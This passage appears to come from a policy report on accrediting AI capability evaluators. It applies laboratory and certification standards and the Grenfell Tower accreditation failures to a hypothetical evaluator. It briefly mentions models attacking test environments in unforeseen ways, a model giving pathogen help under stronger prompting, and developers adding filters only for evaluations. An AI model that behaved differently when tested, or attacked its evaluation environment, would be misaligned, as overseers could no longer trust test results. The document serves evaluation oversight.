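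ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to document its decision rule and consider the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting an item. Unless a standard or specification already contains a rule, the laboratory agrees on one with its customer. This works well enough when the customer is a factory buying steel, because the factory bears the cost of a bad batch. An AI developer would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model and would obviously prefer the most lenient of the three rules. A regulator or the owner of a testing scheme should therefore choose the rule before anyone sees a score.

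### Elicitation error runs mostly one way

The interval describes how much the score would move if Marlow drew new tasks from the same pool and tested the model again in the same way. Those repeats would all use Marlow's own prompts, tools and budget, so the interval doesn't show what the model could do with better ones. Because prompting can't give a model an ability it lacks, the error from poor prompting mostly makes a model look weaker than it is. There are exceptions, such as prompts that give away part of the answer. If better tools would raise the client's model from 40% to 55%, adding another thousand tasks would only narrow the interval around a score that is too low.

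For this reason a success is stronger evidence than a failure. The AI Security Institute called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Thesis9 notes the institute's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, according to Constantin. A 36-hour limit would have turned at least six of that model's 11 successes into failures.

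ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to account for every significant source of uncertainty. Where the method rules out a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must estimate from theory or experience. Marlow could measure the pass rate at several budgets. If it found 31% at $20 a task, 37% at $50 and 40% at $100, the pass rate would still be rising, though more slowly, and Marlow should report the result as "at least 40%". It should not report the model as below the limit, even if the tasks were independent and the whole interval lay under 50%. Marlow could also give the model to a second team for a week, free to change everything except the tasks, and publish the difference between the teams' scores. Neither step would put an upper limit on the model's ability, but both would give readers some idea of how hard Marlow tried.

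### Quality control, mistakes and reports

Accredited laboratories also have to keep checking that their results are valid. A chemistry laboratory might measure the same control sample every week and plot the readings. Marlow could do this with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because those files stay the same. If the model has scored around 30% all year and then scores 42%, something in Marlow's setup has probably changed. Marlow could also slip a few transcripts with known faults into the grading queue to see whether its graders catch them.

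ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to have a procedure for handling tests it has done wrongly, which the standard calls nonconforming work. The laboratory decides whether to stop testing or withhold reports, assesses how serious the problem is, and considers whether it affects earlier results. If necessary, the laboratory tells the customer and recalls the work. A named person authorizes testing to resume.

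The AI Security Institute's handling of its setup error would meet much of this. It disclosed the error, described the runs as starting from an assumed foothold, and plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version. The error weakens the evidence that the two Astra models could have got in from outside. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, which makes its result stronger evidence of limited capability.

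SWE-bench Verified would be a harder case for an accredited laboratory, because the faults had been there for 18 months. Developers had regularly published scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised other developers to do the same. A laboratory that had issued accredited reports using the benchmark would have to check whether any of their conclusions depended on the 82 faulty problems.

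The test report must identify the method, any departure from it, and the item tested. It must also give the uncertainty when this affects a verdict, mark information that came from the customer, and state that the results apply only to the item tested. That last statement is important for AI because the tested version of a model can differ from the released one. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, so the test result does not apply directly to the public product.

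Full reporting also has a drawback in this field, since a published hacking task helps attackers and lets developers train their models on it. In an article that the AI Security Institute summarizes, Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets. Accreditation would help because an assessor bound by confidentiality can inspect the full records. The network advises evaluators to keep complete logs, including those of any grading model, and to record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.

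### Comparing laboratories without a reference model

A laboratory that weighs things can trace its readings through a documented chain of calibrations to the international definition of the kilogram. Hacking ability has no standard unit, and no model has a certified true score. When traceability to a standard unit is impossible, ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use another appropriate reference, such as a clearly described method that the field agrees is fit for purpose. For Marlow, this would mean an agreed version of the tasks, grading rules and budget, with records linking the 40% result to each of the 200 runs. Two laboratories could then show that they had measured the same thing, although the tasks might still be a poor measure of hacking ability.

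Proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results, is more promising. An open-weight model would be a convenient item because every laboratory can use a digital fingerprint to confirm it has the same files. Hosted models are riskier because, as the international network warns, providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The network tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. That would catch a faulty server, but it is an awkward check for an evaluator whose job is to test the developer's claims.

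When no true value exists, organizers of proficiency tests often use the participants' consensus and flag any laboratory far from it. In a capability test, this could flag the best evaluator. Suppose four evaluators test the same model on the same tasks and get 38%, 41%, 44% and 61%, for a median of 42.5%. If the organizer expects a normal spread of 5 points, the last score is 3.7 times that far above the median, beyond the usual threshold of 3 for investigating a laboratory. But if the transcripts show that the model really broke into the target systems, without cheating or leaked answers, that evaluator did the best work and the other three missed about a third of what the model could do. The highest score confirmed by a check of the transcripts would be a better reference than the consensus.

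A comparison with fixed prompts and settings would instead show whether evaluators can run and grade the same procedure consistently. An accreditation body would need both kinds of comparison, since an evaluator could do well on one and badly on the other.

Members of the international network have run three similar joint testing exercises. The first two were in November 2024 and February 2025. The third tested AI agents, with Singapore's institute leading work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK's leading work on cybersecurity. Members concentrated there on problems of method, such as how testers set up and grade an agent, more than on the models' scores. These exercises are useful groundwork, but they are not yet proficiency tests. Nobody set a standard that an institute could fail, so an accreditation body could not use them to decide whether Marlow is competent.

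### Accrediting methods that change every few months

Some people doubt that accreditation can work at all when the methods change so fast. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. An accreditation body that needed several more months to assess the method would have approved a test that no longer separated the best models. The Frontier Model Forum raised a deeper problem in its comments to NIST, which is that it is difficult to specify in advance which capabilities of a general-purpose model to test. By contrast, the forum says, software that detects pneumonia in X-rays has narrow, well-understood inputs and outputs. Accreditation could even do harm if evaluators kept using an outdated test suite because it was on their certificate.

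Supporters can answer that laboratories in other fields change their methods too. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use methods it developed itself, and requires a changed method to be validated again only if the change affects the original validation. Under a flexible scope of accreditation, a laboratory may change its methods within limits set by the accreditation body, without waiting for a new assessment. For example, a food laboratory with a flexible scope can add another pesticide to a screening method it already runs. The accreditation body assesses how the laboratory develops, validates and approves changes, and later examines a sample of them.

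Marlow's flexible scope might cover automatically graded cyber tasks that language-model agents attempt in isolated networks. Marlow could then add tasks, test new models and replace its scaffold, but a study of whether a model helps human attackers would fall outside the scope. Replacing the model that grades transcripts might take a week. Marlow would run 200 past transcripts through the current and new graders, have a human expert settle every disagreement, record the error rates, and have an authorized staff member approve the change.

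The comparison with pesticides is limited because a new model can change what a test measures, while another pesticide leaves the chemistry of the method much the same. In Zero Energy, models carried out original security research, which the AI Security Institute had never seen in its simulated networks. Marlow's old validation might not cover a model that attacks the test environment in ways its engineers never considered. A flexible scope also gives the laboratory more discretion, and it requires an assessor who can tell whether a validation is sound or just well presented. Few people have that expertise, and evaluators and developers also want to hire them.

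Even so, accreditation looks feasible for the parts of the work that change slowly: controlling software, checking graders, calculating uncertainty, keeping records and correcting mistakes. Those would have mattered in both the Zero Energy and SWE-bench cases. Elicitation is harder to accredit, because this year's good practice may be inadequate next year and a written procedure shows little about how well someone does it. An accreditation body could require any evaluator with a flexible scope for capability tests to take a proficiency test every six months, using a recent model and its own choice of prompts and tools. If an evaluator repeatedly fell far below the best verified score, the body could remove elicitation-dependent tests from its scope.

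## Certifying AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42006

Since 2024, companies have been able to get accredited certificates for how they manage AI, though accreditation for capability tests is still mostly a proposal. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold such a certificate, and calls the underlying standard AI's first global trust mark.

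The ISO/IEC 42001 standard came out in December 2023. It requires an organization to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor its performance and respond when problems emerge. An accredited certificate shows that a competent outsider has checked these arrangements, but it does not show that any model is safe.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

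Companies that certify AI management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds 31 pages of requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). The text costs 159 Swiss francs, but NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces most of its requirements.

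Many of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 concern the auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of audit training and supervised practice amounting to ten audit days or three complete audits within the past five years. A team leader must have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under an experienced auditor. Few people had done that when the standard came out, so until the end of 2027 at the latest, three audits of information-security systems count instead.

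These requirements are reasonable for auditing a company's procedures, but an auditor could meet them after three years in data protection and one year on a fraud-detection system, without ever having tested a language model. The team as a whole must know the client's kind of AI and how the client uses it. ISO/IEC 42006 lets the certifier decide whether this means a team auditing a frontier developer needs some knowledge of biological or cyber risks.

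ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding five-page annex on audit time, followed by nine pages of worked examples, according to the contents list in ISO's free sample. Audit time matters because a certifier can undercut its competitors by planning a shorter audit. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the audit team may divide up the calculated time but not reduce the total, and following up on failures requires additional time. A certifier also may not use a preliminary review it carried out for a client to justify a shorter audit.

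The standard is also stricter than ISO/IEC 17021-1 in extending the ban on advising clients to information security, data protection and risk management. Certifiers may not outsource audits at all. They must also have insurance or other cover in proportion to their clients' revenue, which could be expensive for a small certifier with a frontier developer as a client.

### One certificate from application to issue

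Suppose Marlow's largest client, a developer, applies for a certificate. It tells the certifier which activities and sites it wants the certificate to cover, what work it outsources, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. It also supplies a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen to apply. The certifier checks that the proposed scope includes all significant processes and risks, works out what expertise the audit team needs, and accepts or declines the application. If it declines, it must give reasons.

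Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the developer wants to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without the withheld material, the audit can't take place until the developer grants access. Evaluators like Marlow, which often have to accept whatever access a developer offers, could benefit from a similar rule.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors review the design of the developer's management system and judge whether the developer is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records to see whether the developer follows its own policy. Suppose the policy requires a biological-weapons test and a safety committee's approval before every release. The auditors might check three of the past year's nine releases and find that one went on sale two days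 before the committee met.

When a developer fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would be a step toward consultancy, so the developer has to work out both. If the failure is major, the certifier must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage two, it must repeat that stage. For a minor failure, the certifier only has to accept the developer's plan for correcting it.

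As in product certification, someone who took no part in the audit then makes the certification decision. This person may know fairly little about AI, as long as another employee with an auditor's qualifications has reviewed the audit report.

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is an example of the final document. The certifier A-LIGN issued it to the software company Automation Anywhere on 21 October 2025, and it expires three years later. It identifies the version of the statement of applicability and the company's roles as a provider and user of AI. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must also carry a notice that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars clients from putting the certifier's mark on laboratory test reports, so a developer should not put the mark on its capability results.

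### Who accredits the certifiers

Accreditation bodies began accepting certifiers of AI management systems before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. ANAB launched its program in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, and ANSI, its parent organization, later reported that 15 certifiers had applied for or gained accreditation. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that Schellman, a compliance firm, was the first to gain it. ANAB now requires certifiers to meet ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of its own.

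UKAS took longer and ran a pilot. It formed a technical advisory committee to define good certification of AI management, hired specialists on contract, and watched certifiers conduct audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. In September 2025 it listed seven certifiers that were close to finishing, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, and 12 more in a second group.

BSI was the first of them to gain accreditation. On 17 November, BSI (2025) described itself as the first certification body in the world accredited by UKAS, though Schellman had held ANAB's accreditation since the previous year. In the full announcement, published by ITWeb as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. This is partly advertising, because BSI sells the accredited alternative. BSI already had accreditation from the Dutch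 body, RvA, and added ANAB's in March (BSI, 2026).

ISOQAR had joined BSI on UKAS's list of accredited bodies by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its own accreditation. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot is over and that its ordinary assessment teams now handle applications. In August, UKAS also accredited the training and certification company PECB to certify individuals as ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, which PECB (2026) describes as a world first.

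### What the developers' certificates cover

Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, issued Anthropic's certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced it on 13 January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was available. Anthropic says the certificate independently validates its framework for identifying and reducing risks, which includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Schellman's job was to check how Anthropic manages such testing, which doesn't require an auditor to run any tests.

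The scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification takes some effort to find. Anthropic's help page lists the certification among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives neither the scope nor the certifier. A careful customer would need the certificate itself, which Anthropic keeps in its online Trust Center.

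OpenAI discloses more about the scope of its certification but less about who certified it. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", with OpenAI as both producer and provider. On a narrow reading, that leaves out models OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce examine one such model.

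Other companies' scopes are narrower. The certificate that AWS announced in November 2024 covers four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Schellman also issued that certificate. Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued Microsoft's certificate for 365 Copilot and the company's business chat product. All these companies can truthfully advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but it gives customers no assurance about services outside the certificate's scope.

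### A sound certificate and a dangerous model

Suppose the developer with the safety committee has fixed its late approval and received its certificate. Its biological test consists of 50 questions asked with one simple prompt. The model does badly, so the committee judges the risk low and approves the release. A month later, an outside team using better prompts and a search tool gets step-by-step help from the model with making a dangerous pathogen. The certificate is still correct, because the developer assessed the risk, documented its decision and followed its own policy.

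Conversely, a start-up with a small, harmless model would fail the audit if it had no written procedures. Whether a company holds the certificate is therefore not good evidence of whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit to determine that the management system has achieved its objectives. If a developer's objective were to release no model that gives serious help with a weapon, an auditor who took this requirement literally would have to find out what the model can do. In practice, the auditor would probably rely on the developer's own test report, and the standard doesn't require auditors to have the skills to repeat the test. The table compares the skills needed to repeat it with the auditor's own.

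| | Management-system auditor | Capability tester |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company manage its AI risks as the standard and its own policies require? | What can the model do when a skilled person tries hard to bring it out? |
| Background | At least four years in IT or data protection, one year related to AI, and audit training | No agreed minimum; useful experience includes building AI agents |
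| Subject knowledge | Management standards, AI law, risk assessment, the client's business | Hacking, biology or chemistry, and how models fail |
| Evidence | Interviews, observation and records | Scores and transcripts from the model's runs |
| Sampling | Choosing which releases, sites and staff to check | Choosing tasks and the number of runs, and calculating uncertainty |
| Main technical skill | Tracing an incident back to the procedure that failed | Elicitation, and building tests that measure the intended ability |
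| Likely mistake | Accepting a well-documented test that was too weak | Reporting a low score that reflects poor prompting |
| Way to check competence | Watch the auditor conduct an audit | Have the tester examine a model that experts already know well |

An expert in one column could be almost no help in the other. For example, someone who can get a model to break into a network may not know how to tell whether a committee considered a report or only signed it.

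Desai argues that AI assurance needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai's firm sells one of the two, but the argument is sound. Marlow might test a model thoroughly and never learn that the developer changed it before release, or that Marlow's report went unread. Auditors can discover these problems from version records and minutes, but they would be unlikely to notice that the developer's biological test was too easy.

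Calling the standard a "global trust mark" encourages customers to mistake the certificate for a safety rating, though the certifiers' rules already forbid clients from suggesting that the certificate covers a product. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments rightly presents testing before deployment and external certification as separate items.

A certifier could add a capability tester to its team as a technical expert, but under ISO/IEC 17021-1 technical experts may not act as auditors, and an auditor has to accompany them. Because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing, the certifier could not hire Marlow to do part of the audit. It could contract with one of Marlow's staff individually, which doesn't count as outsourcing. That person would have to disclose any past work for the client, and the certifier could use them only if it could show no conflict of interest. There are so few evaluators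 and developers that many of the best candidates would have past work to disclose.

### Attempts to combine the two

CREST, a nonprofit membership organization for cybersecurity firms, has begun accrediting providers that test the security of systems built on language models. *Testing the testers*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports that CREST assesses a provider's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence. The tests must cover the whole system, including the data it retrieves, its memory and the tools it can use. Applicants must already hold, or apply at the same time for, CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a client's systems to find weaknesses.

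Of the three attempts described here, CREST's standard comes closest to accrediting the testers' own skills, but it covers a different risk. A CREST tester checks whether an attacker could trick a company's AI assistant into leaking customer records, while a capability evaluator checks whether the model could help the attacker break in somewhere else. The skills overlap, and a good penetration tester would be a sensible recruit for Marlow. CREST's members are the firms that want the credential, and it is not a national accreditation body like UKAS. Applications are open, but the enthusiasm so far comes from members such as Sentrium, which plans to apply and expects the standard to "reward credible providers".

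The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, an established review of a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Its quarterly tests of AI agents are a clear improvement on a yearly audit, since a company can replace the model behind an agent at any time. Desai calls the pairing promising, but Schellman works in the same market. The offering is also too new for anyone to know how often the tests find faults that the examination misses. A customer would also need to know which tests an agent had passed, because an agent that resists data leaks might still help a user with weapons.

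The more ambitious ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance to organizations that design certification schemes for AI systems themselves. It will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, the general standard on product certification schemes. DAkkS, which is helping to write ISO/IEC 42007, reported that the text was moving to the committee-draft stage, when national experts can comment on it, and expected publication in late 2027.

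A scheme based on that guidance could require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the developer and a capability test from an accredited laboratory, and have a product certifier weigh the two. ISO already allows for schemes that combine ISO/IEC 42006 with product certification. But ISO/IEC 42007 will be a framework, so the scheme's owner would still have to choose the tests and decide how much dangerous capability to allow.

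## Surveillance and withdrawal of accreditation, and the Grenfell Tower case

An evaluator may stop deserving its accreditation within a few years, for example because its best testers have left or one client has come to dominate its income. Accreditation bodies therefore carry out surveillance (checks between full assessments) and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. In Britain, these checks failed badly before the June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, which killed 72 people. UKAS had accredited both the certifier that vouched for the tower's cladding panels and the laboratory that tested its insulation.

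### The accreditation cycle

The timetable comes from ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2017), in 2023.

Suppose Marlow, the invented evaluator, applies for accreditation of its cyber tests. The accreditation body reviews Marlow's documents and appoints a team with enough expertise to judge Marlow's competence. Marlow learns the assessors' names in advance and may object to any of them, with reasons. The team then examines a sample of Marlow's tests, staff and sites, chosen partly by risk. It normally also watches Marlow's staff carry out a test, which is called witnessing, and the accreditation body must justify leaving this out. People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation.

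After that, the standard limits how long the accreditation body may wait before it looks again.

| Check | What it covers | Longest interval under ISO/IEC 17011 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A sample of the scope of accreditation | Two years |
| On-site visit | Work, staff and records at the accredited organization's premises | Two years, unless another technique, such as a remote assessment, achieves the same aim |
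| Witnessed work | A real test, inspection or audit | No fixed interval |
| Full reassessment | Every requirement of the standard | Five years |
| Extraordinary assessment | A complaint, a change or another cause for concern | No schedule; the accreditation body decides |

The two-year limit applies to a sample of a laboratory's work, so an accreditation body can visit on time for years and never see a particular test. Some bodies set stricter limits. ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022) requires at least one office assessment and one witnessed audit a year for certifiers of management systems, and allows a shorter cycle for a certifier that needs closer monitoring. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, can also shorten the intervals or make an extra visit at any time, according to its *Surveillance phase*. Marlow would issue 24 reports in two years, so a yearly visit seems the minimum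 for an AI evaluator.

The accreditation body confirms the date and plan of an ordinary assessment beforehand, so Marlow would know when it was going to be assessed and could be more careful than usual that week. Medical-device makers, by contrast, can face unannounced audits.

### From a finding to withdrawal

When assessors find that Marlow has broken a requirement, they report a nonconformity to it in writing. ISO/IEC 17011 doesn't set a deadline for correcting it, so the accreditation body does. Marlow must also work out what caused the problem and how far it extends. If two of its graders had no authorization on file, for example, Marlow would have to check the reports they had worked on as well as supply the missing forms. The accreditation body reviews Marlow's response and can ask for evidence or visit again.

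If Marlow doesn't correct the problem, the accreditation body can suspend all or part of Marlow's accreditation, permanently remove some tests from its scope, or withdraw it. The accreditation body must start the withdrawal process if there is evidence that Marlow committed fraud or deliberately falsified or hid information.

UKAS's *Sanctions* describes how suspension and withdrawal work in Britain. UKAS suspends accreditation when an organization can no longer meet the standard and its work therefore has a significant probability of being invalid. It usually expects the organization to recover within three months but can allow up to nine in exceptional cases. An organization can also ask to be suspended, for example because key technical staff have left. UKAS generally withdraws accreditation if a suspended organization fails to fix the problems, and the organization then has to apply again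 from the beginning.

Accreditation can be suspended and reinstated quickly. TWI Certification, which certifies welding inspectors, announced the suspension of its accreditation on 10 July 2026 in *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026). It had its accreditation back on 21 August after completing the required actions, according to its notice *UKAS Accreditation Reinstated* (2026).

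Suspension has little effect on work already done. Existing certificates and reports stay valid unless the organization is found to have issued them incorrectly, and the organization itself contacts the affected clients. If UKAS suspended Marlow for bad grading, last year's reports would stand until someone showed which of them were wrong. UKAS keeps the reasons for its sanctions confidential, so readers of those reports wouldn't learn about the bad grading from UKAS.

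### How often UKAS imposes sanctions

UKAS's *Sanctions* also includes quarterly counts, which add up as follows.

| Period | Imposed suspensions | Imposed withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15 | 7 |
| 2021 | 13 | 7 |
| 2022 | 39 | 12 |
| 2023 | 36 | 16 |
| 2024 | 29 | 15 |
| 2025 | 21 | 25 |
| January–June 2026 | 30 | 10 |

In the 12 months to June 2026, UKAS imposed 36 suspensions and 25 withdrawals. It labels these as counts of organizations but seems to count each accreditation separately, and it appears to leave out sanctions that cover only part of an accreditation's scope. UKAS has granted nearly 3,000 accreditations, according to *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026), so in a year it suspended about 1.2% of them and withdrew about 0.8%. Sanctions on certifiers are especially rare, accounting for only 8 of the 183 suspensions since the start of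 2020. Hospital laboratories account for 13 of the 19 suspensions in the latest quarter.

Many more organizations resign their accreditation than have it withdrawn. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), as updated on 26 October, lists 19 imposed withdrawals in the previous 12 months and at least 140 resignations since mid-December. About a quarter of the resignations are mergers of one accreditation with another. UKAS gives no reason for most of the rest, and some organizations may have resigned to avoid sanctions. One asbestos firm resigned its testing accreditation in December 2025, two months before UKAS withdrew the firm's inspection accreditation.

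The same list shows a hospital laboratory in the north of England that had been under imposed suspension for 11 months, which raises doubt about the nine-month limit. This may just be poor record-keeping, since the list still includes three suspensions that had already ended in withdrawal.

A sanction rate of around 1% a year could mean that nearly all accredited organizations comply, since they had to pass a demanding assessment that the weakest applicants presumably never pass. It could also mean that UKAS catches problems early. UKAS delivers 37,000 assessment days a year, more than 12 for each accreditation, and a laboratory that corrects its nonconformities on time never appears in the table. A count of nonconformities would help test this explanation, but the quarterly figures cover only sanctions.

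The suspension rate may also reflect weak enforcement. UKAS charges fees to the organizations it assesses, and suspending one disrupts that organization's clients too. Suspensions tripled between 2021 and 2022. British laboratories are unlikely to have become three times worse in a year, so the rate probably depends partly on UKAS. The pandemic may have kept assessors away in 2020 and 2021, in which case the low figures for those years reflect fewer visits rather than better laboratories.

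A low withdrawal rate is therefore poor evidence of good work. The certifier and the laboratory in the Grenfell case kept their accreditation for years and would have counted as successes during that time.

### What the certifier and the laboratory did

The certifier was the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses construction products and issues certificates that manufacturers use in their marketing. The laboratory was the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government agency privatized in 1997. The official inquiry into the fire examined both in its second and final report. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) describes how both organizations let manufacturers shape what the public was told.

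The tower's cladding panels, made by Arconic, consisted of 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminum. Builders could rivet the panels on flat or, as at Grenfell Tower, fold them into "cassettes" that hang from hidden rails. A French laboratory had tested both forms in 2004, but Arconic gave the BBA fire results only for the riveted form. Some people at the BBA knew that the method of fixing could affect how such a panel burned, yet the BBA never asked for results on cassettes. In January 2008, it issued a certificate stating that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface, a British rating for limited spread of flame, without distinguishing between the two forms.

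The BBA did even less checking of K15, an insulation board from Kingspan that builders used in small amounts on the tower. In 2008 it certified K15 as Class 0, although no test data existed to support this. Until December 2013 it accepted Kingspan's own wording on fire performance. The first two versions of the certificate advised designers to consult Kingspan about using the board on buildings over 18 meters, which in effect let the manufacturer approve its own product.

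BRE's failures were in testing. For many years it was the only organization in the UK able to run BS 8414, a large-scale fire test of a complete cladding system. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed this test in February 2014. According to the inquiry, the manager of BRE's burn hall then advised Celotex on how to improve its system, though the manager denied this. The system Celotex tested in May contained extra fire-resistant boards, which the manager knew about but the test report didn't mention. An AI developer could similarly add a filter to its model for the evaluation and leave it out of the released version.

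BRE also softened a report for Kingspan. After a disastrous test in 2007, BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after they put out the flame source. At Kingspan's urging, BRE reported only that the system as a whole had not met the criteria.

Moore-Bick and colleagues traced the BBA's failures to a conflict between attracting paying customers and examining their products rigorously. They found an "ingrained willingness to cultivate customers" and saw no reason to think the faults were confined to the two products they had studied. At BRE they found a similar desire to accommodate existing customers. The manager of its burn hall had also never been trained in independence or impartiality, and did not know when advice to a client became improper. The law firm CMS notes in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report* that the inquiry called BRE "complicit" in the misrepresentation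 of some products and blamed the BBA's "incompetence" for much of the manufacturers' success in misrepresenting products.

### What UKAS checked and what it missed

UKAS had years to find these problems, but its assessors tended to check whether the BBA had followed its general procedures, not whether its judgments about a product were sound. The BBA's contract with Arconic listed subjects to assess, such as "behaviour under fire", but did not say what the BBA's project manager had to do to assess them. An assessor who compared the file with the contract could see that someone had considered fire, but not whether they had done it properly.

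UKAS also missed its own deadlines. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's 13 product categories every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed wall and cladding products only once, in 2009. It was also supposed to witness a BS 8414 test at BRE every four years. It has no record of witnessing one from 2008 to 2011, and although it planned to witness one every year from 2011 to 2016, it did so only in 2016. It found then that BRE had no formal written procedure for the test. An assessor who had attended the Celotex test in May 2014 and compared the structure with the drawings might have noticed the extra boards, although Celotex might have left them out if an assessor had been there.

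Because UKAS could see only a sample of the work, it depended on both organizations to report their own mistakes. The BBA learned in 2014 that its K15 certificate contained a very serious misstatement about fire, but it neither told UKAS nor recorded the error where UKAS would find it. At BRE, UKAS assessors criticized the internal audits in 2012 and threatened not to renew BRE's accreditation. BRE satisfied them at the next visit and improved somewhat in 2013, but the assessors recorded delays again in 2014 and 2015. Each time, they accepted a correction without making BRE find out why the problem recurred. The pattern may have begun earlier, since The Independent reported evidence given to the inquiry that UKAS had repeatedly identified faults in BRE's work since 2005.

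The most worrying episode came after the fire, when UKAS assessors visited the BBA twice, in July and August 2017, specifically to review the certificate for Arconic's panels. They had also received a complaint that the BBA lacked competence and paid too little attention to fire. On the first visit they required two corrections, one about tall buildings and one about Arconic's name, both of which the BBA had already planned. They declared that test data supported the certificate but did not notice that the data covered only riveted panels.

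The assessors reviewed a file that included letters from 2007 in which Arconic negotiated the wording of its certificate with the BBA, but they apparently drew no conclusion about the BBA's independence. Marlow's log of drafts would give an assessor the same kind of evidence.

Their leader had worked for the BBA until 2012, and UKAS's only assessment of the cladding category, in 2009, had covered some of that person's work. UKAS recognised the potential conflict but judged that five years was long enough, because its policy required only two. Marlow's two-year bars on former employees would have allowed the same appointment, since once such a bar expires, a former employee can assess work from before they left.

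Four years later UKAS backed down under pressure. In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew several of its BS 8414 test reports because the material tested did not represent the product it was selling. UKAS learned of this five months later, when a manager saw an article in the construction press. It sent an assessor on an extraordinary visit to BRE, where the assessor found weak records and internal audits and suggested that a repeat might justify suspension. BRE objected. UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, and later withdrew that too because a routine assessment was due. The same assessor carried out that assessment and made many adverse findings, but they concerned BRE's performance in 2021, and the older failures were no longer discussed.

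Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that UKAS relied too much on trust and should have been more searching, "even sceptical". They also called its powers surprisingly limited, because it could do no more than suspend or withdraw accreditation. Yet UKAS does not seem to have considered suspending the BBA even after the fire. Suspension would have been harder to use against BRE in the years when nobody else in the country could run the test. Governments could face the same difficulty with AI evaluators if only two or three can test for a particular danger.

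### Replies, reforms and the BBA's suspension

In its closing statement to the inquiry, UKAS accepted that its dealings with both organizations showed a need for improvement. After the report came out, UKAS said that it had already changed its assessments in response to the fire. Its contracts now make clear that accredited organizations must report significant developments, and that confidentiality does not bind UKAS in cases of fraud or danger to health or safety.

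The inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived the BBA, but added that robust procedures would have prevented this. Cuffe's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*, in the trade magazine Inside Housing, reported that the inquiry regarded the manufacturers' "systematic dishonesty" as a very significant reason for the dangerous cladding.

The inquiry wanted a single construction regulator that would also be responsible for certifying products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to have it certify products, saying this would give it a conflict of interest of its own. The government promised stricter oversight of the private certifiers instead. The housing ministry (MHCLG) now reports to Parliament on its progress, most recently in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026).

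In the same month as that report, UKAS suspended every accreditation the BBA held. UKAS and the BBA give very different accounts of the case. BBA (2026) attributes the suspension to a change in corporate structure. In July 2025 the BBA moved its business from a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders, to one limited by shares, to attract outside investment. In September a UKAS team recommended transferring the accreditation to the new company. UKAS refused the transfer in December, sent the same team back unannounced in February, and suspended the BBA on 26 February. The BBA says its structure did not change between the team's two assessments, and it has appealed.

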